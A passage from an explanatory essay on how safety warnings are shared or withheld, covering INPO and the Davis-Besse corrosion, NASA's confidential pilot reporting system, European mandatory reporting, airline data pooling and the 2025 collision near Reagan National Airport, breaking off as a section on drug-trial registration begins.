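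A specific warning came in 2001, when the Oconee plant in South Carolina, whose reactors are the same make as Davis-Besse's, found dangerous cracks in its tubes. That August the NRC asked plants at high risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, in the spring. An extra shutdown would have cost it roughly $1 million a day in lost sales.

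NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the company the expense, although the NRC's chairman disputed this. The NRC's public ratings still listed the plant among the good performers. An NRC task force later found that the damage was preventable, and that the agency, the company and the wider industry had all failed to follow up what they knew from other plants.

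INPO's part is harder to judge because it does not publish its scores. The corrosion had probably been under way for at least four years, so INPO's teams had presumably visited more than once while the acid was building up. They either missed the problem or failed to get the company to deal with it. News of Oconee's cracks had reached Davis-Besse in good time, but the outside checks on whether the plant had acted failed at both INPO and the NRC. The plant had a good reputation, and each organisation could take some comfort from the other's approval.

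FirstEnergy lost about two years of operation and roughly $600 million, and later paid more than $33 million in penalties and related payments. In 2003, after several cases of this kind of corrosion, INPO began sending specialist teams to look for leaks in the cooling systems of similar reactors. In November 2004 it issued its first principles for safety culture, meaning the values and habits that make people put safety first. It now reviews safety culture at every evaluation and discusses it with the chief executive. This addresses the right problem, since Davis-Besse's staff already had the evidence. But it also requires INPO's visitors to judge attitudes, when in 2002 they had missed even a heap of rust-coloured acid, or failed to get anyone to act on it.

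### Who may read the reports

INPO defends keeping its evaluations private with the same argument about candour that it used in court for its event reports. Its officials also told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and lead them to aim only for the legal requirements. The reports list failures to reach a standard of excellence, so even a good plant's report is unpleasant to read. INPO's members must keep the reports inside their own organisations and try to keep them out of lawsuits.

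The NRC handles the evaluations carefully for the same reason. Its inspectors at each plant have to read them, check that the company has reported any serious safety problem, and record that they have done so. But its rules in 1991 barred them from taking copies or basing regulatory action on what they read. If the agency held copies, the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO accepts one limit on secrecy. If it learns that a company has broken federal rules without reporting it, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

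The 1992 appeal ruling in *Critical Mass* protected INPO's event reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. For information that companies had to hand over, the court kept an older, stricter test. To withhold it, the government had to show that release would make such information harder to obtain in future or would cause substantial competitive harm. A report on a badly maintained transformer would have had trouble meeting the second condition, because it reveals little that a rival could use.

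In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A newspaper had asked for the amounts that individual stores received in food stamp payments. The court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. INPO's reports seem to meet both conditions easily. A safety exchange in another industry could now share reports with a federal agency on similar terms without proving that publication would help its members' competitors.

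Secrecy has kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC dropped a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry, as it did with Brunswick and the relief valves. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in sixteen of those it might have published. The public could usually find the basic facts of each event in the reports that plants must file, but not the NRC's view that the same thing could happen elsewhere. GAO recommended that the agency publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject.

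The case for complete secrecy is weaker than INPO suggests. INPO's harshest letter about Peach Bottom became public in 1988, and no utility left INPO as a result. That was only one leak, about a plant that was already notorious, and staff might well be more guarded if they expected their remarks to be published routinely. But INPO could publish the scores after a few years and keep the interviews confidential. Outsiders could then check whether plants with poor scores went on to have more trouble, which they now have to take largely on trust.

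### More openness, but not to the public

INPO's president, Robert Willard, told the March 2026 conference that the institute was more transparent than ever. He meant that it tells its members more about what it thinks of them and shares more with the NRC. He said that thirteen years earlier "we weren't very transparent with our regulator". The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects in its oversight, so plants don't have to report the same figures twice. None of this gives the public access to INPO's evaluations.

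At the same event, the NRC discussed plans to reduce its inspections, citing the industry's long record of good performance. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, who has worked for a nuclear utility and at INPO, recalled finding that one plant's maintenance plan included almost $1 million of work only because inspectors had asked questions. The inspectors had found no violation, and Nieh thought the money could have gone into more reliable equipment. Maria Korsnick, the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, said that if the NRC looked at something less often, companies would consider checking it more themselves.

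The NRC has relied on INPO in this way before. In 1982 it cut its special inspections of plant management from ten plants in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar and more thorough work. The cut may have been sensible in itself, but Peach Bottom suggests that chief executives take INPO more seriously when the NRC might close their plant, and at Davis-Besse neither organisation made up for what the other missed. Willard told the conference that the industry believes in a strong, independent regulator because "it benefits us".

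## NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots

On 1 December 1974 strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The aircraft was in cloud, about 44 nautical miles from Dulles, when a controller cleared it to approach runway 12. The captain took this to mean that the flight could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude he had read on the side view of his chart. The overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch of the route, which he noticed but decided did not apply to him. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

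The crew and the controller had each relied on the other to keep the aircraft clear of the mountains. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew believed that a controller would not clear them for an approach until their path was free of obstacles. The controller did not class the flight as a "radar arrival", a term the FAA had never defined, so FAA procedures did not require him to give the crew a minimum altitude. Half an hour earlier, another crew had received a similar clearance, asked what altitude was safe, and landed without trouble.

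### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In October 1974, about six weeks before the crash, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The safety board did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United. The pilots realised how low they had been only when they reviewed the chart after landing. They reported the incident to a programme United had started that January, which let pilots describe incidents anonymously and without punishment.

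A United representative contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the aircraft on radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several of its other pilots. They all read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend any change to the FAA. It warned its own crews in a notice that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. TWA's pilots, who were cleared for the approach 44 miles out, never got that notice.

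United had no obvious commercial reason to keep the incident from TWA. It probably saw the incident as one crew's mistake, and nobody was responsible for asking whether crews at other airlines might repeat it.

Linda Connell, who ran NASA's reporting system until 2018, was more critical of the FAA. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, she said United had told the FAA about its crews' confusion and the agency had not known what to do with the information. According to the safety board, United spoke to one control tower and made no recommendations. The board's account was written within a year of the crash and is probably more reliable. But the US Air Force and TWA itself had both warned the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". Like the NRC before Three Mile Island, the FAA already had the information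 it needed, and the board listed its failure to act as a contributing cause of the crash.

### The FAA asks for reports

Witnesses told the safety board that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. The FAA responded with a programme covering incidents after 30 April 1975. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it within five days. The programme excluded accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

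But the reports went to the FAA's headquarters, so a pilot who had broken a rule would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. The form had spaces for a name and signature, and a box to tick for anonymity "to the extent permitted by law". The programme failed. Connell said that the FAA had received no reports after six months, but Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, repeats a claim that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that there had been at least a few.

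Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. Eisenbraun describes an earlier study of midair near collisions, after which participants believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA had also run a reporting scheme for near misses from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew the scheme's immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the FAA ended the scheme. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports under the new system, and proposed NASA instead.

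### NASA takes custody

NASA could not punish pilots and did not compete with airlines. Researchers at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying and had begun work on an anonymous reporting system. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity, while NASA receives and analyses the reports as a neutral custodian.

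The FAA also needed the organisations that represented pilots, controllers and aircraft owners to recommend the system to their members. They agreed after the FAA made changes that kept airlines' names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. These changes protected companies more than pilots. According to the FAA, the database omitted makes and models until 1995, so for almost two decades researchers could not use it to find out whether one type of aircraft kept having the same problem.

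In 1976, NASA's reporters received almost the same immunity as the FAA had offered the year before, including the same five-day limit. Yet NASA's programme received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of its work. The main difference was that NASA held the reports instead of the FAA, so who held them seems to have mattered more than the terms of the immunity. Pilots' and controllers' organisations, most of which had opposed the FAA's programme, were also encouraging their members to report, partly because NASA was involved.

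### What happens to a report

A pilot who misreads a clearance and descends too early can report the event to NASA on a form, usually online, which takes about half an hour to fill in. The form has an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details, and NASA stamps the strip with the date and time. Many airline pilots report to a programme run by their own airline, which can forward a copy to NASA.

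Two analysts screen the report within three days, according to Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a presentation by Connell's successor. The analysts include pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They look for three things:

- **Crimes.** NASA sends these reports to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name still attached.
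- **Accidents.** These go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, also with the name attached.
- **Urgent hazards.** NASA removes the identifying details and quickly warns the FAA or whoever else can deal with the danger.

Analysts can telephone the pilot if they need more information. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and keeps no copy. After that, it cannot identify who wrote the report, even if a court asks. The passengers' families who obtained Comair's internal reports would have got much less from NASA.

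Removing the strip does not fully de-identify a report, because the details of the story can still reveal who wrote it. Analysts also delete the names of people and companies, make the date and time less precise, and often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current version of its circular, states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. This statement is more convincing because it comes from the agency from which NASA withholds the names.

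NASA matches reports that describe the same event, so an analyst can compare, for example, a pilot's account with a controller's. It then codes them by subject and adds a selection, about 7% of all reports in 2018, to a public database that anyone can search, including rival airlines. NASA can publish these reports because it has removed the names, and because they are mostly about human mistakes, confusing charts and badly marked runways, which reveal few trade secrets. INPO has to keep its event reports private because they identify the plant.

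The system can add to a single airline's warning by matching reports of the same problem, as it did in an early case at Las Vegas. On a moonless night, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave him a heading to fly. The pilot became worried about the mountains and had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA already had a report of the same thing happening to someone else, and it told the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas. Either report alone might have seemed to describe an isolated problem with one controller, much as United's crew seemed to have misread a chart.

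NASA can also warn people outside aviation. When mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled passing pilots, NASA issued an alert, and complaints reached the state's energy commission. The operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. But NASA cannot order anyone to act, and it has no equivalent of INPO's plant visits. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* explains that NASA does not monitor whether anyone has acted, because it wants to stay neutral.

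### What the immunity covers

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The only exceptions are information about accidents and criminal offences.

The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from radar or another pilot. In that case it can investigate and find that the pilot broke the rules, but under its circular it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

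- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that the person lacked the qualifications or competence to do the job.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

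A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and reports it nine days later will normally avoid a fine, although the violation stays on record. If the same pilot strays again three years later and reports it, the FAA can impose a penalty, but it still cannot use the report as evidence and has to prove its case from other sources.

The waiver binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot or a passenger from suing one. The circular covers fines and suspensions but does not mention permanent loss of a licence. Most air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

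### The fight over immunity in 1979

The original waiver was broader. One person's report protected everyone involved in an incident, even if other people had seen them break the rules. In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver. He wanted to keep reporters' names secret but punish violations that the FAA discovered by other means.

Bond had some evidence that the waiver did harm. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to drop another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. Bond said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also argued that the FAA would lose little if the system collapsed, because it already knew about most of the problems NASA reported.

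Pilots' and controllers' organisations objected, and a congressional subcommittee held a hearing in April. Its chairman, John Burton, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. NASA's managers examined a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those, the waiver did not apply because the conduct was deliberate or otherwise excluded, but FAA staff had apparently dropped the cases anyway. The waiver did obstruct enforcement, but the FAA's own mistakes made the problem look worse.

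Since Bond's compromise, the waiver has covered only people who file reports themselves and can prove it, and the FAA has been able to finish its investigation and record a violation even when the waiver applies. A previous violation also disqualified a reporter. At first, this applied to any violation since the programme began. In return, reporters got 10 days to file instead of five, and the FAA wrote its ban on using the reports into its regulations.

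The compromise did not stop people from reporting. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) put the figure at about 32,000. The increase does not prove that Bond's original plan would have been harmless, because he had to leave much of the immunity in place. The change may also have raised the count without making pilots more candid, since each pilot now needs to file a report, whereas one report used to protect the whole crew.

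### More reports, but not many more alerts

NASA received 94,302 reports in 2017 and more than 100,000 in 2023. In 2025 it estimated it could receive up to 126,000 a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a filing to the federal office that approves government forms. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says it has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

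In the 2025 estimate, airlines forwarded 107,100 of the 126,000 reports to NASA. People sent the other 18,900 directly, which is fewer than the total number of reports in 1997. NASA still acts as the outside custodian and provides the public database, but most pilots' reports now also go through their employers.

Alerts have not kept pace with reports. NASA issued 130 alerts in the system's first quarter, about one for every 11 reports. In 2023 it issued 243, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, or fewer than one for every 400. Perhaps the system found the most obvious hazards early, and many newer reports probably describe familiar ones. Money may also be a reason. Connell said in 2018 that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. NASA now spends about $3 million a year on processing the reports, or roughly $24 each, which pays for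 little of an expert's time.

### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

A rate needs a count of events and a count of opportunities for them to happen, such as landings. NASA has neither. It knows how many people chose to report, and this depends on how many events took place and how likely people were to report them:

number of reports = number of events × average reports per event

Two hypothetical airports each have 100,000 landings a year. The first has 50 near misses and the second has 20. If people file 0.2 reports per near miss at the first airport and 0.8 at the second, NASA receives 10 reports from the first and 16 from the second. The safer airport appears more dangerous, and nobody could detect the error from the reports alone.

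The immunity makes this self-selection worse, because people who have broken a rule have an extra reason to file. Connell said about 42% of reports had nothing to do with infractions, so the rest presumably did. Awareness of the system also varies between groups, so the number of reports from each group is not a reliable measure of how many mistakes it makes. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics.

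The public reports do not name the airline, which makes it harder to compare airlines by reports per flight, even though researchers can look up how many flights each one operates. NASA also does not investigate the accuracy of most reports. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures, and it advises against using the reports to measure trends.

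The record number of reports in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of a healthy safety culture, although NASA called it a sign of one. More reports could mean that people trust the system more, that airlines forward more reports to it, or that more things are going wrong.

The reports are much better for finding hazards and learning how they arise. A single account can show that a trained crew can misunderstand a particular clearance, and a few more can show what the crews had in common. Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who led the project in its early years, thought the value lay in studying the narratives rather than counting them. TWA's crew needed to know that pilots could misread the approach to Dulles, and United's report in October 1974 showed this even though it could not show how often it happened.

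### Europe makes some reports compulsory

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff to report certain kinds of events within 72 hours of learning of them. They usually report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to notify the national aviation authority. A voluntary channel takes reports of other hazards. An employer whose analysis finds a safety risk must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final ones within three months, whereas NASA cannot demand any such follow-up.

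In Europe the regulator therefore receives the reports, an arrangement that American pilots refused to accept in 1975. The regulation compensates with legal protection. National databases may not record personal details, and employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what they report. Authorities may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

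European pilots who report a mistake are better protected against their employer than American pilots are, but not always against the regulator. If radar also records the mistake, the European authority can use that record to bring proceedings. In the United States, the FAA would usually have to waive the penalty because the pilot had reported the mistake to NASA.

Mandatory reporting also reduces self-selection, since staff are not supposed to decide for themselves whether a listed event is worth reporting, but a pilot who was the only one to notice a mistake can still stay silent. The European reports are harder for competitors to learn from than NASA's. Anyone can read NASA's published reports online, but the European reports go into a central database that the public cannot search, and an airline that wants information from it has to apply to an authority and explain why.

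## How airlines pool safety data

A pilot who flies too low without noticing cannot report the mistake, but the aircraft's flight recorder logs it. American airlines now collect both employee reports and flight recorder data, and send much of both to a shared database. An airline can learn from the database that a problem it had blamed on its own pilots also occurs at its competitors.

### What each airline collects

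Employees report safety problems through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the source of the reports that a judge gave to the Comair plaintiffs in 2008. ASAP began as a test with one airline's pilots, and the FAA first issued guidance on it in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. To set up a programme, an airline signs an agreement with the FAA and, usually, the employees' union. Each party has a seat on an event review committee, which decides whether to accept a report and what to do about the problem. It might retrain a pilot, for example, or ask the airline to rewrite a checklist.

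An FAA inspector therefore reads the pilot's account, which American pilots refused to allow in 1975. In return, under the FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002), neither the employer nor the FAA uses an accepted report to punish the person who filed it. The immunity that comes with a report to NASA binds only the FAA. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification or gross negligence.

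The recordings come from a second programme, flight operations quality assurance (FOQA). Software checks the data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as an approach flown too fast. Managers normally see the results without the pilots' names, and only a designated gatekeeper, often from the union, can contact the crew to ask what happened.

Several laws limit what the FAA can do with this material. A 1996 law lets the agency withhold safety information that companies volunteer if releasing it would discourage them from supplying more. A regulation bars the FAA from using FOQA data to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A 2012 law exempts ASAP reports, FOQA data and analyses based on them from freedom of information requests. But these laws apply only to the FAA, so a judge in a private lawsuit can still order an airline to hand over its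 own files.

### Who holds the pooled data

In 1996 two crashes, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, killed 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission told the FAA to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. That autumn the government and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which adopted the same goal. CAST brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. They study a hazard, agree on remedies (called "safety enhancements") and carry them out voluntarily.

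CAST at first based its work mainly on past accidents. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry added Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to look for hazards in flights that ended safely. Seven airlines joined at first, and more than 220 operators now take part, including business aircraft and helicopter companies.

The FAA pays for ASIAS, but the data go to MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE removes the names, combines the airlines' data with radar and weather records, and gives members the results. Since 2010 an airline has been able to compare itself with an industry average. It can learn, for example, that its aircraft land too fast more often than average, but not which competitor does best.

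Even the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, has limited access to the pooled data. Under a 2012 agreement, described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the agency may ask only about specific accidents involving American airlines. The ASIAS board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the answer.

| Material | Who holds it | Who can see it |
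|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports | The airline | The review committee and ASIAS analysts; other members see only combined results |
| FOQA recordings | The airline | The airline's own analysts and ASIAS; other members see only combined results |
| ASIAS database | MITRE | Members, as combined results; the NTSB, on conditions |
| CAST's remedies | CAST | Anyone |

Small operators have the most to learn from the pool. NBAA, a trade association for companies that fly business aircraft, points out that many small operators do not produce enough data to understand their own risks. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 flights. An operator with 20,000 flights a year would expect to see it once in five years and might well dismiss it as a fluke. The ASIAS pool has recordings from more than 32 million flights, which would contain about 320 cases.

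### Parallel runways at Denver

At Denver's airport, aircraft approaching runway 16L can come close to aircraft approaching the parallel runway, 16R. Airliners carry a collision warning system that first alerts pilots to a nearby aircraft (a traffic advisory) and then, if the two keep closing, instructs them to climb or descend (a resolution advisory). Approaches to the two runways were triggering resolution advisories. An airline could see the alarms in its own cockpits, but the hazard came from how the two sets of approaches were arranged, which no airline controlled.

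ASIAS began studying the risk of midair collisions in 2008. In 2022 its analysts supported a team from the FAA and the industry that assessed the danger at Denver, and this work led to a new approach to runway 16R. Aircraft on it come in at an angle of 3° to the runway instead of straight. The extra room this creates depends on how far out the aircraft is:

extra sideways distance = distance from the runway × tan 3°

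If the new path meets the old one at the runway, then five nautical miles out it is roughly 1,600 feet further from the neighbouring path than the old one was. In 2023 the FAA published a notice to tell operators about the work.

According to ASIAS, the change ended a decade-long effort. INPO warned every nuclear plant about Brunswick's transformer within about three months, but redesigning the airspace over a busy airport is much harder than sending out a report. ASIAS doesn't say how many alarms there were before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unclear. An earlier study of terrain warnings led to action faster. ASIAS finished it in 2008, and CAST adopted the first remedies based on it the next year.

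### How much safer did sharing make flying?

In autumn 2007 CAST reported that the rate of fatal accidents had fallen by 83%, slightly more than its goal. ASIAS started that same autumn, so it cannot have caused any of the decline, though people sometimes cite the decline as a success for pooled data. Some airlines already had ASAP and FOQA programmes, which may have helped.

Aircraft, warning systems and training were all improving in the same decade. The FAA required airliners to carry modern terrain warning systems by 2005, and these are designed to prevent one of the deadliest kinds of crash. CAST promoted some of the same improvements, so the effects of cooperation and technology are hard to separate. Fatal accidents are also so rare that the rate varies widely from year to year, and any comparison that starts near a year as bad as 1996 will exaggerate the improvement.

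The record of ASIAS, the airlines' data pool, starts in 2007. No crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, and January 2025. McCollum, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, attributes the country's safety record "in large part" to ASIAS. MITRE, which runs the programme, published that article, and the claim is hard to test with so few crashes.

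The remedies that came from the pooled data are better evidence that sharing helps. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counted 19 such safety enhancements. In 2014, CAST adopted its first enhancements based entirely on pooled data, rather than prompted by an accident or incident, after ASIAS found aircraft straying from their departure routes. Airlines could hardly have found some of these problems on their own. But the count does not show how many crashes the enhancements prevented, and sharing probably helped by an amount nobody can measure.

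### Why airlines do not compete on safety

Airlines gave up little competitive advantage by pooling this information. They fly the same few types of aircraft into the same airports, under the same controllers, so a hazard at Denver threatens all of them. Passengers have no good way to judge which airline is safer, and an airline that advertised its safety would remind them of crashes. An accident at one airline also hurts the others, as it does among nuclear operators. Recordings of how pilots fly reveal something about an airline's operations, but its routes and fares are already public.

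The pool's rules support this truce. Members agree to use the data only for safety. MITRE also removes names, so no airline can publish a ranking that puts itself first.

Relations between airlines and their own employees have been more fragile. In October 2008 the pilots' Aviation Safety Action Program at American Airlines lapsed because the company and the pilots' union could not agree on renewal terms, mainly how far it should protect pilots from discipline. They did not revive it until 2009. Delta's pilots had also lost their programme in a dispute with management. Neither the danger of a crash nor the law had changed, but the reports depended on an agreement that either side could decline to renew, and pilots who distrust their managers have good reason not to report their own mistakes.

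### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, was a member of ASIAS and had both an ASAP and a FOQA programme.

The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that ran beneath the approach to that runway. A helicopter over the bank at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, or less if it drifted over the water. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear. The Black Hawk's crew said they had the jet in sight, but they were probably looking at a different aircraft, and their altimeters probably read about 100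 feet too low.

After the collision, the NTSB searched the existing records for earlier close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport.

| Record | Period | Encounters | Who had access before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data analysed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA and ASIAS |
| The closest of these | Same period | 85 within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA and ASIAS |
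| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Each airline for its own, and ASIAS |
| Resolution advisories in FOQA data | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Each airline for its own, and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | Army |

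The 15,214 encounters, about 13 a day, are less alarming than they sound, because a helicopter pilot who can see an airliner may legally pass within a mile of it. Radar does not record whether the pilot saw the airliner. The 85 closest cases, about two a month, are more alarming. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, Price (2026) noted that successive estimates of these encounters conflicted. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close".

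### Why nobody acted

PSA reviewed its pilots' reports, its own recordings and the ASIAS results, which arrived three to six months late. It had no access to the radar counts. The figures available to it for comparing Reagan National with other airports were also misleading. Between 2020 and 2025, aircraft near Reagan National received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

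The collision warning system does not issue resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms near the ground. The final approach to runway 33, where the gap was smallest, therefore added nothing to the count. Traffic advisories continue at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to save them in their FOQA data. ASIAS analyses had identified some risk near bridges further from the runways but missed the greatest risk, which was closer in. They also combined all of the airport's traffic, so the averages obscured the helicopter data.

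The Army knew even less. It did not belong to ASIAS and did not analyse its helicopters' recordings for safety, although Pentagon policy required a programme to do so. An Army official told the NTSB that nobody had funded one. Radar data later showed that, over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopters on that stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The battalion that flew there had no reports on file about the route.

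A helicopter without its own collision warning system can also set off an airliner's alarm without the helicopter's pilots knowing. Nobody routinely told the helicopter operators when this happened. When one operator learned of its part in such events, it changed its procedures. A phone call might have been enough to fix this failure to share information.

The FAA had most of the information. In the three years to May 2025, one of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport for staff to review. Staff classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, but an encounter could be dangerous even if everyone followed them. As with TWA Flight 514 half a century earlier, the agency had received the warnings and not acted on them.

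Controllers at the airport saw the problem without the data. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers from the airport's tower formed a working group. It proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. It also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots", including the site of the later collision. The FAA refused, saying hotspots were for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why the route stayed where it was.

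Some staff also had reasons not to report problems. A former quality specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. But controllers said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and they had filed 520 reports about the airport in under 13 years.

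More sharing would have helped the Army and PSA, but it would not have forced the FAA to move the route. INPO's plant visits give it some leverage over utilities, but CAST and ASIAS have none over the FAA, which pays for the database, regulates the airlines and runs the airspace. The two programs work well when an airline can fix the problem or the FAA is willing to. At Reagan National, only the FAA could fix the problem, and nobody could require it to respond to the controllers.

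### What changed afterwards

On 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. It later removed the rest of the route, and used radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, intended to ensure people act quickly on lessons from near misses.

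In its final report, adopted in January 2026, the NTSB named the position of the route as a probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on earlier recommendations. It also blamed errors by the helicopter crew, the workload in the control tower and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter error. It ranked the lack of effective data sharing lower, as a contributing factor. That order seems right, since the FAA was best able to prevent the collision and already had the evidence.

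Several of the report's 50 recommendations would change who sees safety data. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter, list every one in a public database, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved. It also wants the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data. Aviation usually keeps such data secret, but publishing the encounters should not make pilots less willing to report, because the data come from radar rather than voluntary reports.

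The FAA does not have to accept any of this. The NTSB complained that during the investigation the FAA repeatedly failed to supply material it had agreed to provide. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, objected to the FAA calling some requests "out of scope".

Congress has taken up another recommendation, for cockpit equipment that shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. In an NTSB simulation of the collision, such equipment alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds sooner than the jet's existing system did. In November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA had told the NTSB it would not pursue further requirements of this kind.

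These displays work best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, which the Black Hawk was not doing. An Army investigation released in October 2026 found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On 17 November two senators announced that Congress had agreed to require the equipment in airliners and other civilian aircraft. Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not settled the terms for military aircraft or passed the bill.

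## How drug companies were made to register their trials

Drug companies had more to lose from openness than airlines or nuclear operators did, because one drug company's bad results do little harm to the others. If a trial shows that an antidepressant does not work, doctors can prescribe a competitor's. The company that paid for the trial loses sales and may face lawsuits from patients, while its competitors learn for free that a line of research is probably not worth pursuing. Most of the pressure to disclose therefore came from outside the industry.

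### How a hidden trial misleads doctors

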